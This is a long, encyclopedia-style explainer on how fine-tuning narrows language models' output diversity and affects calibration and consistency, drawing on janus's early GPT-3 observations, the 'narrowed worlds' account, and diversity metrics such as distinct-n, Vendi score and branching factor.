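# Effects of fine-tuning on output diversity, confidence and consistency in language models

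## How fine-tuning changes a model's range of answers

Fine-tuning, or post-training, is all the training that developers give a language model after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict general text. Fine-tuning turns a program that continues documents into one that answers questions and follows instructions, and it usually makes the answers more alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) gave a pretrained model and 12 fine-tuned versions of it the same prompts, 16 times each. On average over 15 tasks, the answers from versions that had gone through every stage of fine-tuning had well under half the pretrained model's variety in meaning.

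Most of the dispute is over what a narrower range of answers means for users. Someone who wants the melting point of tin loses nothing when a model stops giving four different figures, but a novelist who wants forty ideas for an opening chapter may be much worse off.

### Probabilities, sampling and temperature

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

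$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

A language model defines a probability distribution over every answer it could write, and the answer a user sees is one sample from that distribution. To produce it, the software picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it picks a token that marks the end. Ancestral sampling uses the probabilities unchanged, while nucleus sampling first removes the least likely tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it involves no chance.

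Temperature, $T$, is a setting that divides a model's scores before softmax. Suppose four continuations have probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they become roughly 53, 30, 13 and 3%, and at 2 they become roughly 33, 28, 23 and 16%. A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it, but neither changes the ranking of the continuations.

Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures in bits how evenly the probability is spread. It is zero when one option is certain and 2 bits when four options are equally likely. The 40-30-20-10 case has an entropy of about 1.85 bits, equivalent to 3.6 equally likely options.

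The same arithmetic shows why raising the temperature is a poor way to restore variety once training has concentrated the distribution. If fine-tuning raises the first of the four options to 97% and leaves 1% for each of the others, doubling the temperature lowers the first to about 77% and raises the others to about 8% each. This restores some of the spread but not the old 30-20-10 ordering among the other three, because their new scores are equal. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short critical note on the website of the essayist Gwern, calls the temperature setting useless after this kind of training. That is too strong for the 97% case but about right for an extreme one, since an option at 99.99% still has 98% after the doubling.

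### What a base model matches

A base model is a language model after pretraining and before any fine-tuning. Pretraining adjusts the model to lower its cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens in the training text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. The lower that probability, the larger $-\log p$ is. The average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies. If three in ten texts that begin a certain way go on to mention rain, the best prediction is 30% for rain, and a model that always predicts rain does worse. An ideal base model would therefore reproduce the variety of its training text, including its errors and insults.

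In practice, base models produce somewhat less varied text than their training data contains. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, took openings of three to five tokens from the training data of three families of open models and compared the models' continuations with those in the data. They measured variety as an effective number of distinguishable outputs. For the OLMo family, this was 339 for the training text, 297 for ancestral sampling and 219 for greedy decoding, and the other two families showed the same pattern. The continuations were only two to four tokens long, so the result is weak evidence about whole stories. It does mean that a base model is an imperfect record of human variety, though a convenient baseline for measuring what fine-tuning removes.

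### The stages of fine-tuning

Few developers publish their full training sequence. The Allen Institute for AI did so in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), so studies of this subject often use that model family, as Karouzos and colleagues did. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the one after it trained the model to handle long documents. Fine-tuning came last and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For the 32-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning took about nine of the 56 days of training.

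The distinction between base and fine-tuned models is less clear than the definitions suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into the middle stage of training, before fine-tuning, so even their base model has learned from some assistant-like text.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model on prompts paired with example answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), describing an earlier model of the same family, states that the loss is still that of next-token prediction. SFT therefore rewards the model for imitating the distribution of example answers. If 60 of 100 example stories end happily and 40 sadly, a model achieves the lowest loss by writing happy endings 60% of the time.

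SFT therefore does not have to narrow a model's range of answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, using responses from three large social surveys. They measured how often two independent answers to the same question matched, both for the models and for the human respondents. All four models they tested had already been fine-tuned by their developers. Before further training, three of them gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did (median values). After enough SFT on the survey responses, all four came close to the human rate. On a set of programming problems, some models started out more varied than the human programmers, and SFT moved those models closer to the human level too.

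The range of a fine-tuned model's answers depends partly on the choice of training examples. Skobelev and colleagues trained on answers from large numbers of people. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 that Karouzos and colleagues studied learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by two other language models. A model that accurately imitates only two sources will give a narrow range of answers. Training on too few examples can also make a model's answers too uniform or too varied.

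**Preference tuning** uses comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict these choices. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the language model directly to the compared pairs, without a reward model. It also does not generate new answers during training. *Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this saves much of the work that PPO requires.

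If readers slightly prefer happy endings, a model trained on their preferences earns the highest average score by writing happy endings every time. It gets no reward for matching the 60-40 split. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) warn in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that a slight majority among the people who supply the comparisons can become a strong preference for the majority view in the model. Developers usually limit this shift with a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the model moves away from the starting model. A larger penalty coefficient, β, keeps the model closer to where it began.

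**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** replaces the learned reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a solution is correct. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, describes its use on school and competition mathematics and on instructions that a program can verify. Every correct answer receives the same reward, so the reward does not favor one valid method over another or encourage the model to keep a second method once the first works reliably. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, this stage used about 105,000 prompts and no KL penalty.

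### Diversity, confidence and consistency

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, measured models' confidence by asking each question 100 times, starting afresh each time, and counting how often each answer came up. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that each have one indisputable answer. For example, if 70 of a model's 100 replies to "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" name Michio Sugeno, the correct answer, the model's confidence in that answer is 70%. A model is calibrated if, among the questions on which its most common answer comes up 70% of the time, that answer is right 70% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. In every model tested, more common answers were more often right, but frequency and accuracy roughly matched only in o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from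 2024.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sent five versions of the request "Write a story" 1,000 times each to four current models. Of the 20,000 stories, 51% mentioned a lighthouse, 26.5% had a character named Elias, and 88% contained at least one of just 11 words. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the stories as in a collection of recent novels, and it was also rare in Olmo 3's pretraining text. All four models were fine-tuned, so the counts alone don't show that fine-tuning caused the repetition, but the rarity of the words in pretraining text suggests that it did.

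Output diversity is how much the 100 answers differ from one another. It should be low for the award and high for the story. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and it matters most where an answer can be right or wrong. A model that puts half its probability on lighthouses will write repetitive stories, but this is not a factual error.

A model is consistent if its answer stays the same under changes that should not matter, such as rewording the question. Repeating one prompt word for word cannot fully test this. A model might name Sugeno 95 times in 100 for one phrasing of the question and somebody else 95 times in 100 for another. It would seem confident and show little diversity on each phrasing, but its answers would be inconsistent across the two.

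Agreement among a model's answers does not prove that they are true. Karouzos and colleagues tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions. Taking the most common of 16 answers normally improves accuracy, but here it did worse than taking a single answer because the models had converged on the misconception.

Variety can mislead in the opposite direction. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are three strings and one answer, an example that Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use to explain why they add up probability over meanings before they speak of confidence. The same thing happens with whole stories. In the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the variety of wording in short fiction rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80, while the average difference in meaning between two stories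 fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A reader who counted distinct phrases would have concluded that fine-tuning had made the model more inventive. (How researchers choose among such measures is a subject of its own.)

A model can also state its confidence in words, but its stated confidence may not match its behaviour. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) asked models for a best guess and a percentage confidence. Models from several families gave high percentages to wrong answers.

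### Intended and disputed narrowing

Fine-tuning is partly meant to narrow a model's range of answers. A base model that matches web text will continue an insult with an insult and a confused proof with more confusion. It will also state falsehoods, even when its training text contains none. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves a version of this for arbitrary facts that can't be inferred from the rest of the text. A model that meets the paper's definition of calibration must invent such facts at a rate close to the share of them that appear only once in training. The paper proposes post-training as the remedy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) adds that a system could avoid error altogether by answering from a fixed database and otherwise replying that it does not know, but it would lose the base model's calibrated distribution.

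On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 base model got 56% right at the first attempt and the reasoning version got 93%. Much of the variety that disappeared on these problems consisted of mistakes.

Removing wrong answers does not explain all of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues measured differences in meaning twice, once over all 16 answers and once over the correct ones alone. If fine-tuning only removed errors, the correct answers should stay as varied as before. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the lost variety. It accounted for 57 to 64% on the school and competition mathematics, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions about format. These figures come from one family of fairly small models. The method also works only on tasks with a right answer,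 so it cannot be used for fiction or political opinion, where the loss of valid alternatives would matter most.

Dierking and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a narrow default does little harm as long as the context can override it. For example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with butter to a user it knows nothing about, if it switches when it learns that the user is vegan. The narrowing becomes serious when the model can no longer switch. *Generative AI mode collapse* is more critical of narrowing and suggests that developers may not notice it because each answer looks better than before, and the sameness is visible only to someone who reads hundreds of them.

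Evidence on how fine-tuning affects certainty is also mixed. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on short factual answers and that, in one family of models, DPO damaged calibration far more than SFT did. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that SFT alone and reinforcement learning alone each made calibration worse, but that using the two in sequence improved it. This last result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that fine-tuning makes models overconfident.

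The first question is how general the narrowing is, and how much of it removes valid answers rather than errors. The cause is also unsettled. It could be the training objective, the examples or the raters' preferences, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) finds that the stage that narrows stories most varies with the training recipe and the size of the model. Another open question is whether a fine-tuned model has lost the missing answers, as some early observers suggested when they claimed that fine-tuning narrows the set of worlds a model can write from, or only ranks them low. A user who asks only once can't tell the difference, so testing this requires attempts to get the answers back. If the answers remain hard to get in ordinary use, it matters whether people who use these models to write, make decisions or run surveys end up with a narrower range of answers themselves.

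## Early observations and the claim that fine-tuning narrows a model's worlds

The claim that fine-tuning narrows the worlds a model can write from dates to 2022, when OpenAI offered both base and fine-tuned versions of its GPT-3 models. A researcher who writes as janus gave the same prompts to davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, and to text-davinci-002, a newer model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. OpenAI's interface displayed the probabilities of the most likely tokens, so janus could see how confident each model was as well as what it wrote. Both models are long obsolete, but their behavior is still of interest because it prompted an explanation that closely resembles some in current research.

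### What text-davinci-002 did

When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight bias toward 42. text-davinci-002 had a much stronger bias toward 97. Small changes to the prompt usually didn't change the most likely number. A completely different prompt often did, but the new most likely number still got about 10% to 70% of the probability, compared with about 1% under an even spread.

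People are bad at inventing random numbers, so a model that imitates people should also favor some numbers over others. To rule out this explanation, janus wrote prompts in which someone only reports the roll of a fair die. text-davinci-002 then favored the highest number, and another user who tried a six-sided die found that the model gave six a probability of more than 73%. The model did far better when the prompt imitated a Python programming session in which a program printed the number. Its probabilities were then flatter than davinci's.

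The best-known example is the question "are bugs real?" In janus's samples, text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer, and it gave most of the words in that reply a very high probability, often above 99%. When janus rewrote parts of the reply and had the model continue, it usually followed the new wording for a sentence or so and then returned to the old ending, that each individual must decide whether bugs are real. janus called such endings attractors. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense without first departing from the template.

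The evasive reply was less common than this account suggests. A commenter who looked up the probabilities found that the model began with "There", which led to the evasive reply, about 36% of the time. About half the time it said directly that bugs are real. Another reader, who had expected about 90% after reading janus, repeated the test and got the same figure. Adding a request to answer clearly and concisely raised the share of direct answers above 95%. Although the model was far from certain to start the evasive reply, it was nearly certain of each next word once it had.

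janus also asked for stories in the style of the message board 4chan about a lawyer hired to represent LaMDA, a Google chatbot. In sample after sample, the narrator walked out just as the story was getting started. This puzzled janus more than the bugs did. OpenAI's training examples might well have included cautious replies to controversial questions, but they were unlikely to include many 4chan stories about lawyers for chatbots. The narrowing seemed to have spread to prompts unlike anything in the fine-tuning data.

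A more extreme case came second-hand from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. While he was there, the company accidentally overtrained a model to score high on positive sentiment, and the model ended up describing a wedding party whatever story it was given. At least once it broke off the story and started an unrelated one with a wedding in it. This model was different from text-davinci-002 and had a much cruder training target.

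### The correction and the follow-up

janus at first blamed RLHF and said so in the title of the write-up. This was a mistake. As Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains, OpenAI had made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on highly rated samples from models. It used RLHF, with PPO, for the next release, text-davinci-003. janus changed the title, added a correction at the top and let the observations stand.

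The correction does not rule out RLHF as an indirect cause. For supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI kept only samples that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. One of its researchers said these came from a mix of earlier models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those earlier models had been through RLHF and already gave narrow answers, fine-tuning on their samples would have reproduced the narrowness. OpenAI did not say how it had trained the earlier models.

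Other researchers then compared text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 with code-davinci-002, the base model behind both, rather than with davinci, the older model janus had used for most comparisons. The strong preference for 97 disappeared in text-davinci-003, which should have been the narrowest of the three if RLHF were the main cause of narrowing. Across four random-number prompts, the base model's outputs were not consistently more spread out than those of the fine-tuned models. The researchers suggested that the KL penalty in RLHF limits how far the model's entropy can fall. Supervised fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

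They also ran the 4chan story ten times on davinci, and somebody left in six of those attempts too. They used a low temperature, 0.3, so the result weakens janus's example but doesn't refute it.

The follow-up used only four prompts, and two of them imitated the output of a program, the one setting in which janus had already found text-davinci-002's outputs to be well spread. One critic spent an evening asking for Japanese waka verse and got varied poems from text-davinci-002 but no usable ones from text-davinci-003. The critic argued that the entropy of the next token can miss this kind of sameness, since many different stories can end in the same wedding. The researchers agreed that measurement was difficult. They had tried to compare whole answers by meaning, but abandoned their method because it put large distances between answers that were plainly alike.

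The behavior janus saw does not require RLHF, because text-davinci-002 had not been trained with it. A few prompts about random numbers can't show whether RLHF narrows a model more or less than supervised fine-tuning does.

Anecdotes about a closed model are good evidence that something can happen. A single simulated fair die that comes up six 73% of the time refutes the idea that fine-tuning leaves probabilities alone wherever it has no reason to change them. But anecdotes are poor evidence of how often something happens, because people write up the prompts that gave striking results. They are even worse evidence of cause, because davinci and text-davinci-002 differed in their pretraining as well as their fine-tuning, and nobody outside OpenAI could retrain either model with one stage left out. janus had discussed the supposed effects of RLHF on text-davinci-002 with dozens of people over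 several months, and none of them had pointed out that it was not an RLHF model.

### The narrowed-worlds claim

In December 2022, Jozdien (2022), in *[ASoT] Finetuning, RL, and GPT's world prior*, proposed an explanation for what janus had seen. The post appeared on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. "ASoT" stands for "Alignment Stream of Thought", a label for ideas that are not yet fully worked out.

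A base model's training text comes from a huge number of authors and situations, and a good prediction of the next word depends on which of them produced the text so far. The model therefore behaves as if it gave a probability to each situation that fits the prompt. Jozdien calls these probabilities the world prior; a plainer name is the context distribution. Two samples from the same prompt can differ because they continue different situations, such as a children's book about insects and an argument between philosophers.

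Fine-tuning then adds a large amount of text that is more polite, neutral and careful than most human writing. Jozdien suggests that this text is evidence about the world the model should write from, and so shifts probability towards worlds in which people do talk like that. On this account, "there is no one answer" is a normal reply to an odd question in such a world, and a narrator who senses a quarrel leaves early because quarrels are rare there. Edited answers drift back to the template because it is what usually comes next. For comparison, Jozdien interrupted a wedding toast with the words "you are a murderer", and the continuation soon became wholesome again.

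Jozdien also argues that fine-tuning narrows the model's distribution over possible worlds as well as shifting it, because it gives the new text a great deal of weight. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, shows how this could work. If a training example is twice as likely in a polite world as in an ordinary one, it doubles the odds of the polite world, and ten such independent examples multiply those odds by 1,024. If the training procedure in effect counts each example several times, the odds rise much faster than the evidence justifies. Jozdien does not derive any of this, and gradient-based training need not follow Bayes' rule.

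Jozdien asks readers to expect "middling confidence" in the post's conclusions, says that the idea may not be new or may explain too much, and calls the reasoning about random numbers "slightly shaky". Jozdien also guesses that moderate amounts of reinforcement learning have much the same effect as supervised fine-tuning, but leaves open whether strong reinforcement learning also changes the model in some deeper way.

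The most serious of these worries is that the claim explains too much. For anything a fine-tuned model writes, somebody can imagine a world in which people write that way, so the claim fits every possible output and predicts nothing.

### Separating contexts from answers

The claim becomes testable once contexts and answers are separate quantities. Write $w$ for a context, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the answer:

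$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_w p(w \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, w)$$

The first factor is the probability of the context given the prompt, and the second is the probability of the answer once the context is settled. A change in either can narrow the output.

In an invented example, three contexts have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 after it. The effective number of contexts, which is two raised to the power of their entropy in bits, falls from 2.8 to 1.5. If fine-tuning had only shifted the probabilities, to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a different context would be the most likely, but the effective number would still be 2.8.

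The output alone does not show which factor has changed. Suppose a user asks whether to rent or buy a home, and the base model treats two contexts as equally likely: an estate agent's letter, where the answer is "buy" 90% of the time, and a tenants' newsletter, where it is "buy" 10% of the time. Overall, the model answers "buy" 50% of the time. After fine-tuning, it does so 86% of the time. This would happen if the probability of the estate agent's letter rose to 95% and the answers within each context stayed the same. It could also happen with the two contexts still equally likely, if the rate of "buy" answers rose to 98% in the letter and 74% in the newsletter.

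A prompt with a clear context distinguishes the two explanations. If the prompt clearly comes from the tenants' newsletter, the first explanation predicts that the advice will be to buy 10% of the time, as before, and the second predicts 74%.

Entropy splits in the same way:

$$H(Y \mid x) = I(W;Y \mid x) + \sum_w p(w \mid x)\, H(Y \mid x, w)$$

The last term is the average spread of answers within a context. The term before it, the mutual information, measures how much the answer depends on which context applies. Cutting the number of contexts does not always reduce the total. If the remaining context produces very varied answers, as a Python program that prints random numbers does, the output can become more varied.

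By this test, the die is a problem for the narrowed-worlds claim. In any context where the die is fair and the reporter is honest, each face has a one in six chance, and so does any weighted average of such contexts. A 73% chance of a six must therefore come from changed answers within contexts, or from a shift towards contexts with loaded dice or dishonest reporters. The second explanation is consistent with the claim, but allowing such shifts would let the claim fit any result. One commenter had argued that fine-tuning determines who is speaking but doesn't change the odds of ordinary chance events, which explains the evenly spread numbers from the Python prompt but not the die.

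Another commenter favored a simpler explanation, that fine-tuning mostly makes a model favor its most likely answers more strongly, much like scaling up all its scores. This would sharpen the answers within every context and carry over to unfamiliar prompts, as janus had observed. But scaling cannot change how the answers rank, and text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers seemed unrelated to that of either base model. So neither fewer contexts nor uniform sharpening explains the random-number results on its own.

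The two explanations also differ over how easily a user can move a model to another context. Suppose the prompt contains a clue that is ten times as likely in context B as in context A. If the two contexts started out equally likely, the clue raises B to 91%. If the odds were 50 to 1 against B, the same clue raises it only to 17%. A second independent clue of the same strength brings B to 67% and a third to 95%. If fine-tuning has only lowered the odds of a context, short hints should fail and long, specific prompts should work, and the answers should then be as varied as the base model's. If it has sharpened the answers themselves, they should stay narrow even when the context is beyond doubt. (Later experiments on steering test this directly.)

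These predictions can be tested only if the researcher chooses the contexts in advance, because any set of probabilities can be written as a mixture in many ways, including one with a single context. One candidate for the context is the implied author, a concept from literary theory that Hamilton (2024) uses in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*. The implied author is the personality that a reader infers from a text, which may differ from both the real writer and the narrator. Early models had no coherent personality, which made them awkward in conversation but useful for sampling literature from many perspectives. Instruction tuning gave them a consistent personality.

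More recent work describes the contexts as characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. This resembles Jozdien's claim but is more about who is speaking than what the world is like. The essay *are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out that the proposal leaves a distribution over possible Assistants rather than a single fixed context, and that the conversation so far or the developer's instructions affect which Assistant a user gets.

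The effects of training in one context can also spread to others. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites a quirk that was trained into one persona and then appeared throughout a deployed model. It proposes that how far a learned behavior spreads depends on how the persona in the training context relates to the default one. Such spreading would fit janus's 4chan stories, and it complicates the formula, because training on one context can change the answers in other contexts as well as the odds between contexts.

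### Whether an assistant should sample from possible worlds

One of the first replies to janus questioned whether a spread over worlds was desirable. text-davinci-002 was meant to do what the user asked. The commenter wrote that if a user asks whether something is true and the model's probability is 80%, the model should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in 80% of conversations and "no" in the other 20%.

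The yes-or-no version has 0.72 bits of entropy and the "probably" version has none. The "probably" version is still more informative, because a user who asks only once learns that there is some doubt. With the yes-or-no version, one user in five gets a flat "no" to something that is probably true. A model's answers can therefore combine low diversity with honest uncertainty, provided that they put the uncertainty into words.

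This does not excuse the evasive reply about bugs, since there was no real doubt to express. The same commenter also expected text-davinci-002 to fall short of the ideal and simply say "yes" every time. In that case the uncertainty disappears from both the words and the probabilities, whereas a base model's probabilities would still have shown it. (How well fine-tuned models do on this is a matter of calibration, which later studies have measured.)

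The commenter accepted that variety is sometimes useful, as when a user wants to choose from several drafts or a program takes a majority vote over many attempts. RLHF does not reward variety, since the reward model scores each answer separately. The fine-tuned model is also worse than the base model at producing plausible continuations of ordinary text, even when asked to complete the text. The commenter advised OpenAI to offer both models and keep improving the fine-tuned one until few people outside research had a reason to use the base model.

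## How diversity, confidence and consistency are measured

Researchers comparing OpenAI's early models gave up on measuring differences in meaning. Several better methods are now common, but each leaves something out and their results sometimes differ, so how much fine-tuning appears to narrow a model's answers depends partly on which method a researcher uses.

### Wording, meaning and contradiction

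The simplest measures count words. For distinct-n, a researcher pools a model's answers to a prompt and divides the number of different n-grams, which are runs of n words, by the total number:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams}}$$

Distinct-2 is the number of different word pairs in a set of answers divided by the total number of pairs. Ten answers that contain 1,000 word pairs, 600 of them different, score 0.6. The metric does not account for meaning, so "the rent is too high" and "housing costs too much" count as completely different because they make the same complaint without sharing a word pair. And because the pairs from all the answers are pooled, one answer that repeats itself lowers the score in the same way as several answers that repeat each other.

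Mean embedding distance compares meanings instead. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For $K$ answers with vectors $e_1, \ldots, e_K$, the measure is one minus the average cosine over all pairs:

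$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Embedding-based measurements depend on the embedding model. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) points out that there are millions of models to choose from and that their dimensions have no clear interpretation. The study uses a set of measures chosen in advance, including five embedding models, which prevents anyone from picking the most flattering result afterwards.

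An essay for a tax and an essay against it share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so an embedding model may place them close together. Contradiction scores are meant to detect this disagreement using an inference classifier, a model that estimates the probability that one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment, average over all pairs of answers in both directions, and subtract that average from 1. A score near 0 means the answers entail one another, a score of 1 means they are logically unrelated, and a higher score means they contradict each other more than they agree.

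These classifiers learn from single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues pair the sentences of two answers in order and compare each pair. An extra sentence at the start of one answer misaligns all the later pairs. A high score is also ambiguous, because it could come from a model that offers several defensible positions or from one that is incoherent. The method is not meaningful for program code.

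None of these measures shows which viewpoints a model's answers include. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that answers could vary widely and still omit whole perspectives, or look alike and still keep the important differences.

Some researchers ask another language model to judge how varied a set of answers is. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related score from NoveltyBench, a collection of open-ended questions. The score is based on whether each answer is functionally different from all earlier ones. These judgments are closer to what a user cares about, but they depend on where the judge draws the line between a new idea and a variation.

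*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) measured how well diversity scores from a judge, an embedding measure and an n-gram measure agreed on sets of ten creative responses. When scores were averaged within each of 60 experimental conditions, the rank correlations between measures were 0.55 to 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. The n-gram scores were already close to their maximum in sets the judge rated 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, while embedding distance kept rising to the top level. An n-gram measure can therefore detect that a model is repeating itself but can't distinguish moderately varied answers from very varied ones.

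### Effective numbers of answers

An effective number is the number of equally likely answers that would have the same spread as the model's answers. It is often easier to interpret than a distance. The earlier examples used entropy to calculate it, but other methods can give quite different results.

Suppose a model gives one answer 70% of the time and three others 10% each. The entropy is 1.36 bits, and two to that power is 2.6, so by entropy the model has 2.6 effective answers. The alternative uses the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent samples match:

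$$C = \sum_i p_i^2 = 0.7^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.52$$

Its inverse, $1/C$, gives 1.9 effective answers. This is lower than the entropy figure because squaring the probabilities gives most of the weight to common answers. If the three 10% answers are replaced with thirty 1% answers, the effective number rises to 5.1 when computed from entropy but only to 2.0 when computed from $C$. Entropy is therefore better for studying rare answers, and $C$ is better for measuring how often two users will get the same answer.

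Collision is also easier to estimate than entropy. Sixteen samples make 120 pairs, and the share of pairs that match is an unbiased estimate of $C$. An entropy estimate from 16 samples is usually too low, because many rare answers never appear in the sample.

Exact matching works for survey options but not for essays, because no two sampled essays are identical. Skobelev and colleagues therefore generalise $C$ to the average similarity of two samples, on a scale from 0 to 1. For programs, they compare the structure of the code. This version has the same weakness as embedding distance, since the result depends on the similarity measure.

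The Vendi score gives an effective number without sorting answers into types. It starts from the table of cosines between all pairs of answers, divides it by $K$, and computes the entropy of the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which describe how many separate directions the answers spread over:

$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The Vendi score of 16 answers ranges from 1, when they are all identical, to 16, when they have nothing in common. It can differ between sets of answers that have the same mean distance between pairs. If eight of the answers are copies of one text and the other eight are copies of an unrelated text, the mean distance is 0.53 and the Vendi score is 2. If instead every pair of answers is 0.53 apart, the mean distance is the same but the Vendi score is 7.7.

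The Vendi score combines how different the answers are with how evenly they are spread, so different sets of answers can get the same score. It is 1.75 if 12 answers are copies of one text and four are copies of an unrelated one. It is also 1.75 if there are eight copies of each text and the two texts have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The score usually relies on the same embeddings as the mean distance, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

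The branching factor uses the model's own token probabilities. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, define it as the exponential of the average entropy per token, with entropy in natural units:

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N} H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the output. A factor of 2 means the model has, on average, as much choice at each step as it would between two equally likely tokens. Computing $H$ exactly would require following every possible continuation, so Yang and colleagues sample 50 outputs per prompt. For short outputs, they average the entropy at each step. For long ones, they average $-\log p$ over the sampled tokens, which converges to nearly the same value as the output grows.

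Small differences in the branching factor compound quickly over the length of an answer. A 100-token answer with a branching factor of 1.2 has about 83 million effective paths, and one with a factor of 1.3 has about 250 billion. Many of those paths may be paraphrases of a single answer, because the branching factor doesn't measure differences in meaning.

Because the branching factor is an average, it also doesn't show where the choices occur. Yang and colleagues give the example of a two-token output. One model chooses between two tokens at each step, and another chooses among four at the first step and has no choice at the second. Both have a branching factor of 2. If a user fixes the first token, the first model still has two possible outputs, while the second has one.

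Model families use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, and a tokenizer that produces longer tokens tends to give a lower branching factor. Comparisons are therefore safest within a family. Yang and colleagues' estimates of branching factor also rose steadily as they increased the number of samples from four to 64, so they advise reading absolute values as lower bounds. The ratio of a base model's branching factor to that of its fine-tuned version is more reliable.

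### The choice of comparison point

Whether a diversity score is too low depends on what it is compared with. Suppose people's answers to a survey question split 70-10-10-10 percent across four options, and a fine-tuned model's answers split 40-30-20-10. The effective number of answers, which is one divided by the probability that two random answers match, is 1.9 for people and 3.3 for the model. If the base model had 3.8, fine-tuning has narrowed the model's answers. They are also somewhat narrower than a uniform spread, which would have 4, but far too varied compared with people's.

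Skobelev and colleagues compare the model with people by dividing the model's collision probability by the human one, which gives 0.58 in this example. A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a ratio of 2 means that it has half as many effective answers. Even at a ratio of exactly 1, the model's answers can differ from people's. For example, it could give 70% of its answers to an option that only 10% of people chose.

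The right comparison for a model's diversity depends on the question. The base model suits measurements of what fine-tuning changed, but its variety includes mistakes and irrelevant text, so returning to its level of diversity would not always be an improvement. A human population suits simulated surveys if the researcher has sampled the people the survey is meant to represent. A uniform distribution is rarely appropriate outside games of chance.

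Some prompts imply how likely each answer should be. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, used prompts that imply definite odds, such as a fair coin or a roll of two dice, and checked whether the model's probabilities matched them. Such prompts leave little room for argument about the right distribution, but they are very different from most of what people ask a model to write.

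### Length, temperature, format and quality

Fine-tuned models often write longer answers than base models, and longer texts reuse more words. As *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) explains, distinct-n therefore falls with length even when the content remains varied. A common correction divides the number of different n-grams, $U$, by the number that would appear if someone drew $T$ of them at random from $V$ equally likely ones:

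$$\text{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left(1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

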